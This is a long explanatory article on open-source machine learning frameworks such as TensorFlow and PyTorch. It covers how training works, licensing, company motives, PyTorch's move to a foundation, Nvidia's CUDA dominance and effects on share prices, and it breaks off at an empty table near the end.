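# Open-source machine learning frameworks and the spread of AI capabilities

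## What is a machine learning framework, and what does its release give away?

A machine learning framework is general-purpose software for defining, training and running machine learning models, which are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The best known are TensorFlow and JAX, from Google, and PyTorch, from Facebook (now Meta). All three are open source, so anyone may download, read and change the code and build products on it without paying. The same software runs on a student's laptop and in a company's data center.

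Machine learning frameworks come up in arguments about how fast powerful AI methods spread and whether anyone could slow that spread. These arguments tend to go wrong early because "open-source AI" can mean either free software for making models or free models. Knowing what a framework does makes it easier to see how much a company gives away by publishing one.

### One step of training

A model is a function that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into output numbers, such as a score for "cat". Adjustable numbers in the function determine which output each input produces. Training means running the function on an example with a known answer, measuring how far off the output is, and moving each adjustable number slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. Training a large model repeats these steps over an enormous number of examples.

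A simple model with two adjustable numbers multiplies its input by a weight and adds a bias. If the weight is 3, the bias is 1, and a training example pairs the input 2 with the target 5, the model gives 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, which is 2 more than the target. Squaring that difference gives 2² = 4, the squared error, a common measure of how wrong a model is.

To correct the weight, you need its slope, which is how fast the error changes as the weight changes. You could estimate it by trial. Raising the weight from 3 to 3.001 raises the output to 7.002 and the error from 4 to about 4.008, an increase eight times as large as the change in the weight. You can also calculate the slope directly with calculus. The error changes at a rate of 2 × (7 − 5) = 4 per unit of output, and the output changes by 2, the size of the input, per unit of weight, so the slope is 4 × 2 = 8. The output changes by 1 per unit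 of bias, so the bias has a slope of 4.

Both slopes are positive, so both numbers should come down. With a step size of 0.01, the weight becomes 3 − 0.01 × 8 = 2.92 and the bias becomes 1 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.96. The model now gives 6.80 and the squared error has dropped to 3.24. Further steps continue the same way, each one closing a tenth of the remaining gap:

| Steps taken | Weight | Bias | Output (target 5) | Squared error |
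|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 0.96 | 6.80 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 2.848 | 0.924 | 6.62 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 2.783 | 0.892 | 6.46 | 2.13 |

The user chooses the step size, and a bad choice ruins the run. At 0.2, this small model jumps back and forth between 7 and 3 and never settles. Above 0.2, the error grows with every step. Frameworks offer several methods for taking the step, but the user has to choose one. Willis (2015) walked through much the same exercise in *TensorFlow*, a review of the software's first public release for the Linux news site LWN. He fitted a straight line to a hundred points and remarked that picking the right method is "where the real machine-learning experts get involved".

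A model with only two numbers doesn't need a framework, but large language models contain billions to trillions of them (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025, *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*), used in long chains of operations. Finding each slope by trial would take one extra run of the model per number. Deriving the formulas by hand would take pages of algebra, and more every time somebody changed the design.

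Automatic differentiation removes that work. The programmer writes only the forward calculation, from input to error. As that code runs, PyTorch records every operation, then goes back through the record from the error to the inputs, multiplying slopes as in the example above. *PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) calls this reverse-mode differentiation. A single backward pass gives the slope of one output with respect to every number that went into it, which suits training because there is one error and a great many weights. In early TensorFlow, the user first described the whole calculation as a graph, and the software then added nodes to the graph to compute the slopes. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015), the white paper that accompanied the release, describes this procedure.

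The user can do all this with a few commands. The PyTorch training loop in Ba Alawi's (2025) *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* is under ten lines long, and a single instruction computes every slope in the model.

### From model code down to the chip

Those ten lines depend on a lot of other software. The top level is the model code, which the user writes, nearly always in Python. In PyTorch, a neural network layer is ordinary Python code, and Paszke and colleagues' example of a complete network for classifying greyscale images takes about twenty lines. A researcher with a new idea for a layer can write it and try it the same afternoon. The next level down is automatic differentiation, which also works on the new layer as long as the layer consists of operations the framework already has.

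A framework also includes kernels, which are small, highly tuned routines that each carry out an abstract operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on one particular kind of chip. Abadi and colleagues designed TensorFlow so that one operation could have several kernels. The same model code could then run on an ordinary processor, a graphics chip (GPU) or a chip that did not yet exist when the user wrote the code. A second paper on the system, *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Barham and colleagues, 2016), reports that replacing version 2 of Nvidia's kernel library with version 4 made several popular image models run two to four times as fast.

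On Nvidia's chips, kernels run through CUDA, the company's own software layer. PyTorch's main program runs on the computer's ordinary processor and places kernels in a queue, which the GPU works through while the Python code keeps running. Python is slow, but each kernel keeps the GPU busy long enough that the slowness hardly matters. In another of many such optimizations, PyTorch keeps its own reserve of GPU memory and reuses it, because the CUDA routine that frees memory can hold up the whole program until the GPU has finished all its pending work. Paszke and colleagues write that most users do not know this part of PyTorch exists. Everyone who downloads PyTorch benefits from it anyway, and a large part of what a framework release gives away is years of specialist engineering that the recipient never has to look at.

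CUDA, however, is proprietary. Willis noted in 2015 that TensorFlow, though open source, could use a GPU only after the user had installed Nvidia's closed toolkit. Frameworks can also run on other companies' chips. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026), a progress report from the PyTorch Foundation, lists experimental packages for AMD's chips, updates for Intel's, and initial support for Nvidia's new Rubin generation.

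The last piece of a framework splits training across many chips. The simplest way is to give every chip a full copy of the model and a different share of the examples. Suppose a second chip has the same weight of 3 and bias of 1, and works on the input 1 with the target 2. Its output is 4, and its slopes are 4 for the weight and 4 for the bias. The two chips exchange slopes and average them, getting 6 for the weight and 4 for the bias. Both then take the same step, to a weight of 2.94 and a bias of 0.96. Their models still match, and together they have processed two examples in the time of one. When a model is too big for one chip, the software has to divide the adjustable numbers among several. TensorFlow cuts its graph wherever a connection crosses from one device to another, and puts a "send" node on one side of the cut and a "receive" node on the other.

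The exchange takes time, so the speedup is always smaller than the increase in GPUs. *Announcing TensorFlow 0.8* (Murray, 2016) reported that Google trained a well-known image model 56 times as fast with 100 GPUs as with one. At the scale of today's language models, splitting the work is a speciality of its own and uses additional code, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM, on top of the framework.

### What the licence permits

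Google published TensorFlow under the Apache License 2.0. PyTorch uses a shorter licence, which the Linux distribution Debian lists as "BSD-3-Clause". The differences between the two licences matter little to most users.

*Apache License 2.0*, whose full text is in SPDX's public catalogue of licences, lets anyone copy, modify, redistribute and sell the software anywhere in the world without paying for the licence. Each contributor also licenses any patents that their contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who files a lawsuit claiming that the software infringes a patent loses that patent licence on the day of filing. Those who redistribute the code must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. They need not publish their changes and may put their own terms on them, so a company can build a closed product from an open framework. The licence grants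 no rights to the owner's trademarks and provides no warranty. PyTorch's licence has fewer conditions and no patent clause. Users who redistribute the code must keep the copyright notice and disclaimer, and they may not use the contributors' names to endorse their products. Neither licence restricts who may use the software or for what purpose.

The owner also cannot recall the copies. The Apache grant is worded as "perpetual" and "irrevocable". The BSD text doesn't mention revocation, which leaves some room for argument. A contributor to *License Review Submission*, a 2025 thread on OSI's license-review mailing list, argued that an owner can end a licence that isn't described as irrevocable, but would have to notify each user and prove that the notice had arrived. Mitchell (2023), a software lawyer, thinks in *Two Kinds of “Relicensing”* that even the legal case for revocation is weak, because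 licences of this kind nearly always come about through contracts, and a party to a contract cannot take back what it gave merely because it has changed its mind. PyTorch also has many copyright owners. Its copyright lines go back to 2001 and include two research institutes, several companies, a university and unnamed individual contributors.

An owner can change the licence terms for new work. MongoDB, Elastic and Redis all did so with their database software, but Mitchell stresses that the earlier versions stayed available on the old terms for anyone who wanted to build on them. He does wonder whether revocation is more practical than lawyers assume, since most people now get software from a few central sites. In *On the modification and revocation of open source licences*, Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) propose licences that let contributors force users to update, accept new restrictions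 or stop using the software. They have AI models in mind, and they concede that this would depart from open-source tradition.

So a release permanently gives users access rights, meaning the freedom to use and copy that version, but not control rights, meaning the power to decide how the framework develops afterwards. No common open-source licence obliges the owner to keep working on the project.

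### What stays behind

Linåker and colleagues divide the first and most expensive stage of building a language model into inputs and outputs. The inputs are data, computing power (compute), the software framework, and the model's design. The output is the trained model's weights, the numbers it has learned. A framework release includes one of the four inputs and omits the other three, as well as the weights.

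When Google released TensorFlow on 9 November 2015, for example, it offered the library with its tools, tutorials and examples (Dean and Monga, 2015, *TensorFlow*). The release did not include the image-recognition model Google had trained, which Google promised for later, or the data behind its products. Brookings' *How open-source software shapes AI policy* concluded that data and the pull of a large user base keep Google, Facebook and Amazon ahead on their online platforms, and that access to the same algorithms makes little difference to their rivals' chances.

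A release also leaves out know-how. The documentation explains how to set a step size, but not which step size will keep a month-long run on thousands of chips from collapsing in the third week. Owners also keep some tools private or release them late. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that publishes the weights of its models, runs them on an in-house engine called DeepInfer. Outsiders can rarely measure how much such tools are worth, but Simpson reports that vLLM, a free program for running language models, came within 6% of DeepInfer's speed at generating text with one recent DeepSeek model. This small lead in running one model is little evidence of what private tools are worth in training.

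A framework release does not include a model's weights, and this omission causes the most confusion because companies release weights as well, under similar-looking terms. In the worked example, the framework contains the procedure that turned 3 and 1 into 2.92 and 0.96, and the same procedure would work for any other model. An open-weight release contains the finished numbers of one particular model after all the steps are done. Somebody who downloads the weights can use the model the same day, with only the compute it takes to run it, whereas somebody who downloads the framework must find the data, pay for the chips and get the training right to end up with an equivalent model.

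The licence does not distinguish a framework from a model's weights. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under Apache 2.0, the same licence Google had chosen for TensorFlow ten years earlier. Open-weight models are not necessarily open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves that term for systems whose developers release the weights, the code and either the training data or a sufficiently detailed account of it. Many open-weight models do not meet that definition. But they all need software to run, so each new one adds to the value of the free tools already in circulation.

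### From Torch to PyTorch

Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues (2007) complained in *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* that researchers had powerful algorithms but seldom shared working code, so the existing software was hard to use and worked poorly with other software. They wanted better incentives for researchers to publish code, especially a venue for peer-reviewed software accompanied by a short article.

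Some signatories of the 2007 paper were already releasing free software. Torch, a library for scientific computing and neural networks, began at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland in the early 2000s, and PyTorch inherited part of its code. PyTorch's copyright notice names three of the paper's co-signers, Samy Bengio, Léon Bottou and Jason Weston. Two university projects followed Torch. Theano, from Montreal, let a programmer describe a model as a graph and then generated fast code to train it, while Caffe focused on networks that process images. All three were free and ran on a single machine, which was all most researchers had.

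Google, by contrast, kept its DistBelief system in-house. Dating from 2011, DistBelief spread training over thousands of processor cores, and more than 50 teams at Google and its sister companies used it in products such as Search, Photos and Translate. Dean and Monga admitted that it was so entangled with Google's internal systems that sharing research code with outsiders was nearly impossible. It was also awkward to use within Google, because trying a new training method meant changing the C++ program that held the model's shared parameters. Abadi and colleagues recalled in 2016 that most users worked in easier languages.

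Google released the replacement, TensorFlow, to everyone. The 2015 white paper describes a local version for one machine and a distributed version for many, but the software the public received that November ran on only one machine. Willis called this the one real limit on its parallel computing, and cited a critic who thought it left TensorFlow little different from Theano. Google added distributed training in version 0.8 on 13 April 2016, and Murray described it as one of the features that users had requested most. TensorFlow was not the first free framework available to the public. Wired Campus' *What Google's New Open-Source Software Means for Artificial-Intelligence Research* pointed out that Torch, Caffe and Theano were already open to all. Google added industrial-quality engineering and its name. Google Open Source Blog's *Celebrating TensorFlow's First Year* (2016) reported that more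 than 480 people had contributed code within a year.

Facebook released PyTorch soon afterwards, and it won over researchers because it was easier to use. TensorFlow users had to define the whole graph before running anything, and an error could appear far from the line that caused it. PyTorch ran each line immediately, like any other Python program. Earlier frameworks had done the same, but they were slower or used a less convenient language. TensorFlow made this approach its default in 2019. JAX, Google's newer framework, also works on ordinary Python code, and Paszke and colleagues had listed it by 2019 among tools offering automatic differentiation. Meta has since transferred PyTorch to a non-profit foundation. Theano's developers had stopped work on it by 2017, and Caffe became less widely used.

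PyTorch is the dominant framework in late 2026, at least for building the most capable models, but the numbers supporting this are somewhat weak. The most striking figure comes from Mark Collier, the executive director of the PyTorch Foundation, who said in an interview (Tech.eu's *Pytorch*) that more than 90% of the laboratories developing frontier models use PyTorch. He did not list the laboratories or explain how the figure was calculated. A laboratory can also use both PyTorch and JAX, so the figure doesn't show how many use JAX.

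Counts of research papers show the same pattern. *Clash of the Frameworks*, in The Batch, summarises a Cornell researcher's analysis from around 2019, which found that PyTorch was growing fast in research while TensorFlow still led in industry. By 2023, about 80% of the papers that named a framework at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, named PyTorch. That figure comes from the website Papers with Code, as reported in Ba Alawi's survey, which is rough and still contains placeholder charts.

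TensorFlow does better among developers in general. In O'Reilly's *One simple graphic*, which dates from about the same time as the Cornell analysis, about half of some 1,300 respondents to a survey on business use of AI reported using TensorFlow, and a third reported using PyTorch. Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of programmers, also cited via Ba Alawi, still had TensorFlow slightly ahead. In the most recent figures, from IT Brand Pulse's *Brand Leader Report AI Model Development Frameworks March 2026* (2026), TensorFlow received 37.8% of the votes for market leader and PyTorch 31.9%, but PyTorch was well ahead on innovation with 45.0%. These votes measure reputation, which a framework can keep for years after the newest projects have stopped choosing it.

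## Why do companies release frameworks, and what control do they keep?

PyTorch and TensorFlow are free, but company employees write most of the code. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) found that Meta's staff made about 71% of the changes to PyTorch from its public release to 2024. Google's engineers submitted 83,478 sets of changes to TensorFlow between April 2020 and September 2023, while Intel, the next most active company, submitted 2,280.

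Google and Meta both pay to develop frameworks that their competitors can use for free. Google's reasons are fairly clear, because it sells things people need when they use a framework. Meta's reasons are less clear, and it has since handed formal control of PyTorch to a foundation.

### Free software, paid computing

A product is a complement to another if it becomes more valuable when the other becomes cheap or common. Computing is a complement to frameworks because training a model requires machines, which Google rents out. In *Towards Understanding Open and Coopetitive Platform Ecosystems*, Teixeira, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) followed TensorFlow from its release to late 2024. They concluded that Google gave up intellectual property and got a larger market for its computing and data services. Google also sells TPUs, chips it designed for machine learning.

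A company can earn more by giving a framework away than by selling it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a cloud company has built a framework for its own use and could sell it to 1,000 customers at $5,000 a year. Each user also rents $20,000 of cloud computing a year from some provider. The company has a quarter of the cloud market and keeps 30% of its cloud sales as profit, so an average user is worth 20,000 × 0.25 × 0.30 = $1,500 a year to its cloud business. Selling the framework earns 1,000 × ($5,000 + $1,500) = $6.5 million a year. Giving it away brings in no licence fees and costs, say, $2 million a year for documentation and answering users' questions. But if 10,000 people use the free version, the company makes 10,000 × $1,500 − $2 million = $13 million a year, twice as much.

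The company would do better to sell the framework if the free version attracts fewer than about 5,700 users. Its share of the cloud market matters just as much. With 5% of the market instead of 25%, each user would be worth only $300, and giving the framework to 10,000 people would earn $1 million, while selling it would earn $5.3 million. Giving it away makes sense for a company that already sells a lot of a complementary product and expects many more people to use the framework if it is free.

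Teixeira's team had no revenue figures, so their study can't be used to calculate this sum for Google. They worked from news reports, public statements and the record of who changed the code. Their best evidence on motive is a 2019 interview in which Rajat Monga, who led TensorFlow's development, told the podcaster Lex Fridman why Google had released it. He said that Google's researchers had built on other people's published work and wanted to give something back, that the existing academic software couldn't handle Google's scale or variety of hardware, and that the release could set a standard for the field. He also described how links to Google Cloud helped TensorFlow spread. As a Google employee, Monga could be expected to present the generous reasons clearly, but the wish to publish fits the complaint he and Jeff Dean had made in 2015 about sharing research code.

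### Why competitors help

In the invented example, three quarters of the new demand for computing goes to other cloud companies. This gives them a reason to make the framework run well on their machines, and chip makers have the same reason to make it run well on their chips.

Teixeira and colleagues mapped which companies worked together on TensorFlow each year. They linked two developers if both had edited the same code, and identified employers from email addresses. Over almost ten years, the map included 4,220 developers and 37,831 links. Microsoft, Huawei, IBM and Intel were the first large companies to join, in 2016. Nvidia's developers joined in large numbers in 2017, the year it opened an online hub offering TensorFlow tuned for its GPUs. AMD, Amazon and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, followed in 2018, and the chip designer Arm in 2019. In 2022 Microsoft's developers worked mostly with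 AMD's to make TensorFlow faster on the AMD hardware that runs many of Microsoft's cloud services.

The researchers concluded from this that companies can be "forced" to cooperate with competitors, because a chip maker that ignored TensorFlow would lose sales to one that supported it. The pattern for chip makers is consistent with that. Cloud companies seem to have had more choice. Microsoft and Amazon, then the world's leading cloud provider, both dropped out of the ten most active companies in 2021, when they were putting more work into their own machine learning products, and returned in 2022.

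Counting developers by email address can also miss company staff. The largest group on the map, with 1,386 developers, used Gmail accounts, compared with 979 who used Google corporate addresses. Some of the Gmail users were students and academics, but others were probably company staff. When Yue and Nagle checked the profiles of PyTorch contributors, they found that about 30% of the addresses used by chip makers' employees did not identify the employer.

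### What Meta gets out of it

Meta has no cloud business comparable to Google's, so selling complementary products can't explain why it paid for PyTorch. Yue and Nagle call Meta's willingness to carry most of the cost a puzzle. They suggest several ways Meta might benefit, but admit they are speculating.

Releasing a framework lets a company benefit from its expertise in the software. Meta runs its own products on PyTorch and knows it better than anyone else, so it can quickly adopt whatever outsiders build on top of it. Releasing a framework can also help with recruitment. A company known for the tool that students learn on should find it easier to hire good engineers, perhaps at lower pay, and new staff arrive already knowing the software. Yue and Nagle note that there is little empirical evidence for the wage effect. It is more plausible that free frameworks have increased the supply of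 skilled people. Teixeira's team think that the number of people able to train and run deep learning models has grown from a few hundred, often with doctorates, to many thousands since TensorFlow came out, although free software was only one of the causes.

Meta also gets outside help. Employees of other companies made about 18% of the changes to PyTorch up to 2024, and other people outside Meta made 11%. Most contributors without a known employer submitted only one change. Outsiders wrote a larger share, nearly half, of the project's "issues", the public posts in which people report bugs or ask for features. More than 21,000 people outside Meta wrote at least one. A company that kept its framework private would have to find those bugs itself.

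The last advantage is influence over what others use. According to *The Private Value of Open Source Innovation*, a widely adopted release can improve through its users' contributions, give its owner more control over how the technology develops, and discourage customers from switching to competitors. Meta's leaders have said they originally invested in PyTorch partly to control the technology's future. But a company can lose this influence, as Google did when PyTorch replaced TensorFlow as the standard among researchers. Between 2020 and 2023, Google's engineers submitted 1,614 sets of changes to PyTorch, almost all of them to make it work on Google's chips, while Meta's submitted 247 to TensorFlow.

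### Access rights, control rights and hold-up

Outsiders had access rights to PyTorch from its release, but until 2022 Meta held the control rights, meaning the right to make future decisions, including unforeseen ones. Meta's management set the project's direction. Only Meta employees could give final approval to a change, because Meta ran its products directly from the newest version of the code. The public copy was in effect a mirror of Meta's internal one.

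An outside company can always copy the code and develop it separately, and for many companies the threat of doing so is enough protection. But the copy would need engineers who could keep up with Meta's, and most users would stay with the original. A company whose product has to be compatible with the original therefore can't realistically abandon it.

This leads to what economists call hold-up, where a company invests less than it should because somebody else can change the rules after the money is spent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chip maker could spend $10 million on making a framework run well on its chips. It would earn $16 million from extra sales if the framework's owner kept supporting the chips, but only $2 million if the owner later dropped support. At even odds the expected return is $9 million, so the chip maker doesn't invest, although both sides would gain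 if the owner could make a binding promise of support. The investment makes sense only if the chance of continued support is above 57%.

An app developer has less to fear. It uses the framework through the same commands as everyone else, and the owner is unlikely to change them because that would break every user's code. If a disagreement cut the return on the developer's $10 million investment from $16 million to $14 million, the developer would still invest.

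Yue and Nagle took this reasoning from work on ownership by the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore. They used it to predict that if a framework's owner gives up control, outside companies will contribute more, and chip makers will respond more strongly than app developers or cloud companies. They also expected the former owner to contribute less, since it would have less of a stake in the project's future.

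### What happened when Meta gave up control of PyTorch

In September 2022 Meta announced that PyTorch would move to a new PyTorch Foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after the Linux operating system and many other open-source projects. A board of companies now votes on the PyTorch Foundation's business. Meta, Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had the first seats, and IBM, Intel, Hugging Face, Huawei and several others joined during 2023. The licence didn't change, so everyone kept the same access rights, which made the move a rare chance to see the effect of control rights alone.

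Yue and Nagle collected the contributions of 4,138 people to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023 and identified their employers. Meta and the Linux Foundation had talked privately for more than two years about moving PyTorch to the foundation, and they told a few other organizations in spring 2022. Yue and Nagle therefore treated April to September 2022 as a transition period, and compared how likely a contributor was to submit at least one change in a given month before and after it.

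Employees of outside companies became more active. Based on the paper's coefficients, the share of them active each month rose from about 11.2% to 15.0%, an increase of 35%. The paper reports 25.7% because it divides the rise by the later rate. The rise was statistically significant during the transition. After the announcement it was about as large, but the data were noisier, and the difference between these employees and contributors with no known company affiliation was no longer statistically significant.

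The whole gain came from chip makers. To check that it wasn't just part of the excitement after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Yue and Nagle made the same comparison for TensorFlow, which stayed under Google's control. Their estimates imply these monthly rates, leaving out Meta's staff on PyTorch and Google's on TensorFlow:

| Share of contributors active in an average month | Before April 2022 | From October 2022 |
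|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, chip makers' employees | 10.2% | 19.9% |
| PyTorch, other companies' employees | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| TensorFlow, chip makers' employees | 17.8% | 14.3% |
| TensorFlow, other companies' employees | 9.5% | 4.2% |

On PyTorch, chip makers gained 9.7 percentage points while other companies lost 1.9, a relative shift of 11.6 points in the chip makers' favour. On TensorFlow, both groups became less active, and the gap between them moved by only 1.8 points. A general surge of interest in AI can't easily explain the difference of about 9.8 points between the two shifts.

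The main prediction therefore held up, but the cause is less certain. The Linux Foundation took technical control of only the main PyTorch repository, while the study includes more than 70 related ones. When Yue and Nagle used the main repository alone, the effect shrank from 9.8 to 6.3 points and was only weakly significant, and the effect on the number of changes could have been due to chance. That narrower test leaves out nearly all of Google's work, which went into a separate repository for its own chips.

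The timing also makes it harder to credit the change in governance. Chip makers without a seat on the first board were already much more active between April and September 2022, before the plan was public. Yue and Nagle had no list of the companies that Meta and the Linux Foundation approached, so some of these chip makers may have heard about it. If they hadn't, something else was drawing them to PyTorch. By 2022 machine learning researchers wanted PyTorch, and a chip maker would have had good reason to support it whoever was in charge. Yue and Nagle reply that very few individuals moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch, but a company can shift its effort by assigning different people.

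Practical control also changed less than the announcement suggested. The foundation's board was never meant to make day-to-day technical decisions, and as of July 2024 only Meta employees could give final approval to changes. The chip makers may have cared more about the formal promise than about who approved changes. Linux Foundation staff did say that companies raised concerns with the board about support for particular chips.

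Meta's contributions to PyTorch did decline, but by less than it appears. Its employees' monthly activity rose from about 12% to 16% during the transition, then fell back to about 12% once the move was public, and several senior contributors left the project just before the announcement. The fall is statistically significant when the baseline starts in April 2021 instead of April 2020. The abstract of the September 2024 version, which Harvard lists as Nagle (2024), *Igniting Innovation*, called Meta's decrease "significant", while the April 2025 draft calls it "small". Meta chose when to hand over PyTorch, so it may have been planning to spend less on it anyway. Meta contributed less and chip makers more, so the project as a whole gained very little.

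Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation and from GitHub, the website that hosts PyTorch's code. The PyTorch paper discloses this and says that neither had any role in the research. *Frank Nagle CV* (Nagle, 2025) lists four Linux Foundation grants between 2018 and 2024, shared with a colleague and totaling about $1.66 million, and lists the PyTorch paper as still under review in September 2025. Despite this funding, the paper reports some results unfavorable to shared control, and the authors warn regulators not to promote it "at all costs".

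### The foundation in 2026

The PyTorch Foundation has since taken on other projects, including vLLM, which runs language models; DeepSpeed and Ray, which spread training and other heavy work over many machines; and Safetensors, a file format for weights. In 2026 it added Helion, a tool for writing kernels in Python. Futurum's *Can PyTorch Foundation’s Multi-Project Strategy Reinvent Open Source AI?* argues that no single company offers this range of tools under neutral management. Futurum is an advisory firm that does business with technology companies, including some it discusses. The PyTorch Foundation says its main conference has grown from about 300 people to more than 3,000, and it scheduled conferences in Paris and Shanghai for 2026.

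In OpenInfra's *Stewardship, Not Ownership*, Mark Collier, the foundation's executive director, promises to run it "without privileging any single contributor, vendor, or use case". The board is neutral in that rivals sit on it together, but its members have a lot to gain or lose. For example, in 2025 PyTorch's *Governing Board* listed the AMD director responsible for a family of data center GPUs as a member.

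### The pull of CUDA

Nvidia was the only chip maker whose contributions to PyTorch fell after the handover. Yue and Nagle suspect that it had never been at much risk of hold-up. Nvidia had worked on PyTorch almost from the start, most users owned its GPUs, and PyTorch already ran on them through CUDA. PyTorch fully supported only Nvidia's GPUs until March 2021, when version 1.8 added an official package for AMD's chips, labelled as a test release.

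Making PyTorch run well on another chip takes a lot of work. The manufacturer has to write its own kernels for PyTorch's basic operations, such as matrix multiplication, and connect them to the dispatcher, the part of PyTorch that selects which kernel to run. It also has to manage the chip's memory well enough to keep the chip busy, and support the compilers, which combine sequences of operations into faster ones. The manufacturer has to maintain all of this as PyTorch changes, so it has to care about who controls the framework.

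Google did this work for its TPUs in an add-on called PyTorch/XLA. It had used TensorFlow, a free framework, to bring people to its computers, but once those people preferred PyTorch, it had to make its computers work with PyTorch. AMD and Intel are still adding PyTorch support for their own chips.

The best recent evidence on how these efforts play out comes from llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on one's own computer. It isn't a training framework, but it also needs kernels for every kind of chip. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines 7,681 changes that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. By the end of that period, llama.cpp supported 17 kinds of hardware backend, the code that connects a program to a particular chip or graphics system. The CUDA backend had received roughly 800 changes, nearly twice as many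 as the second-place backend, which was for Apple's chips. Nvidia's staff made only a small part of the CUDA changes, and volunteers and other companies made the rest.

AMD and the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads each have a programming language that closely copies CUDA's commands, so they added short files that replace every CUDA command with their own equivalent when the program is built. They benefit from all the work that goes into the CUDA code with very little work of their own. The drawback is that Nvidia decides what the commands are, and its competitors have to follow.

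An alternative is a common standard that no chip maker owns. llama.cpp also supports Vulkan, an open system for programming GPUs of any brand. Nvidia's engineers had made almost no changes to the Vulkan code before late 2024, but by 2026 they were making about half of them. One of their additions relies on a feature that only Nvidia's hardware has, and another developer immediately asked whether a version for all brands could follow. Lee and colleagues read this as Nvidia steering the open alternative back toward its own chips. But chip makers ordinarily make such changes so that their products run fast, and the same code still runs on other brands. The data don't show whether Nvidia's additions made the code slower on other brands' chips.

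Among llama.cpp downloads labelled by hardware, CUDA versions made up 24.3%, Apple's 8.7%, Huawei's 6.3%, AMD's 5.5% and Intel's 4.5%. By one estimate, Nvidia takes 80% to 90% of the revenue from AI chips in data centers, and AMD takes about 7%. Open software has given Nvidia's competitors a way into home computers, but it hasn't yet done much for them in the data centers where companies train large models.

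### Does openness extend the power of large companies?

Some critics think such releases mainly strengthen the companies that make them, as David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024. Lee and colleagues, who include Widder, summarise the argument as saying that even a completely open model doesn't let people take part meaningfully while a few companies own the computers needed to train and run it. Brookings makes a similar argument about frameworks when it points to the big platforms' data and users.

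llama.cpp began as a way to run models without the cloud, and its code remains free under a permissive licence. But individual volunteers made about 65% of the accepted changes in its first months and only about 30% by 2026. In February 2026 the core developers became employees of Hugging Face, the website where most people find open-weight models. Hugging Face also maintains the script that converts models into the format llama.cpp reads, and the program can download models directly from its site. Users have kept all their access rights, but the company is involved in most of the steps between a model's publication and its use on a laptop, and it profits from being the site where most people start.

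Another complaint is that companies profit from unpaid work. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) traces this complaint to an older literature on how businesses use what volunteers make. The complaint fits some projects better than others. Meta did most of the work on PyTorch and gave it to outsiders, whereas companies that published models typically contributed nothing to the llama.cpp code that runs them. Across the 69 model families with at least five changes, the models' owners made 6.7% of the changes, and the core team and people with no known employer made most of the rest.

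Foster accepts much of the criticism but doubts that it settles the economic question. Foster argues that companies open parts of their AI systems to win a market, and that competition for technological leadership keeps pushing them to do so. Whatever the motive, people who use the releases get cheaper tools, learn skills and may pick up enough of the technology to compete. Even a partial release can bring these benefits, so it can be useful when a company keeps the important parts to itself.

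The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the critics are mostly talking about control and Foster is mostly talking about access. The harder question is whether a company can turn a popular free framework into lasting power. TensorFlow is a good test, since Google owned it, funded it and had a head start, yet users left when something better came along. PyTorch's licence would let them leave it too. CUDA has been much harder to leave because it's proprietary, it works only with Nvidia's chips, and years of other people's free code depend on it. If the critics are right, power collects in the layer below the framework and in the data centers, and a company can hold both without owning any open-source software.

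Lee and colleagues propose a rule requiring anyone who publishes a model above a certain size to supply tested code for running it on at least one system other than CUDA. They also propose that governments pay for the upkeep of shared tools. The rule would move some of the work from volunteers to the companies that release models. It would do little about training, which accounts for most of the dependence on Nvidia and involves larger programs and more expensive chips.

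## Who gains from a free framework?

A free framework benefits Google's cloud business because computing is a complement to the framework. Other companies can gain in the same way if they own a complement that competitors find hard to copy. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, applied the same idea to careers when he advised people to offer "a scarce, complementary service to something that is getting ubiquitous and cheap" (quoted in Rock, 2022, *Engineering value*). Data, chips and skilled people stayed scarce after frameworks became free, and many companies that did not help write TensorFlow or PyTorch already had some of them.

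Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supermarket chain could use ten years of sales records to train a model that predicts demand and saves $1 million a year in waste. The engineers to build and run it cost $600,000 a year, so the chain gains $400,000. Then a free framework makes the work easier to learn, more people learn it, and the cost of the engineers falls to $450,000. The chain now gains $550,000. A competitor can hire the same engineers but doesn't have the sales records, so the chain keeps the gain. If every chain had records like these, competition would push them to pass most of the saving on to shoppers.

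An investor who wants a 10% return and expects the gains to last would pay $4 million for this project before the change and $5.5 million after it. The value rises as soon as investors expect engineers to become cheaper, before the chain has hired anyone new, so it makes sense to look for the effect of a free framework in share prices.

### Share prices after TensorFlow

Google's release of TensorFlow in November 2015 surprised most of the industry, so other companies could not have hired in advance to profit from it. Economists call such an event a natural experiment because the companies under study didn't choose it. Rock excluded Google from the analysis because it had decided to release TensorFlow.

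He measured AI skill with LinkedIn data that included over 180 million job records and over 52 million records of skills members listed on their profiles. He added up the skills of each publicly traded company's staff for every quarter from 2014 to 2017 and matched the totals to the company's accounts.

His method compares changes. If a company with AI staff grows from $10 billion to $12 billion while a similar company without them grows from $10 billion to $11 billion, the estimated effect is the extra $1 billion. Rock did this for all the companies at once, allowing for their assets, the education of their staff and the staff's other technical skills. The estimates vary a lot with the companies he included and the way he counted AI skill:

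| Companies | How he counted AI skill | Estimated rise in market value after the launch | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
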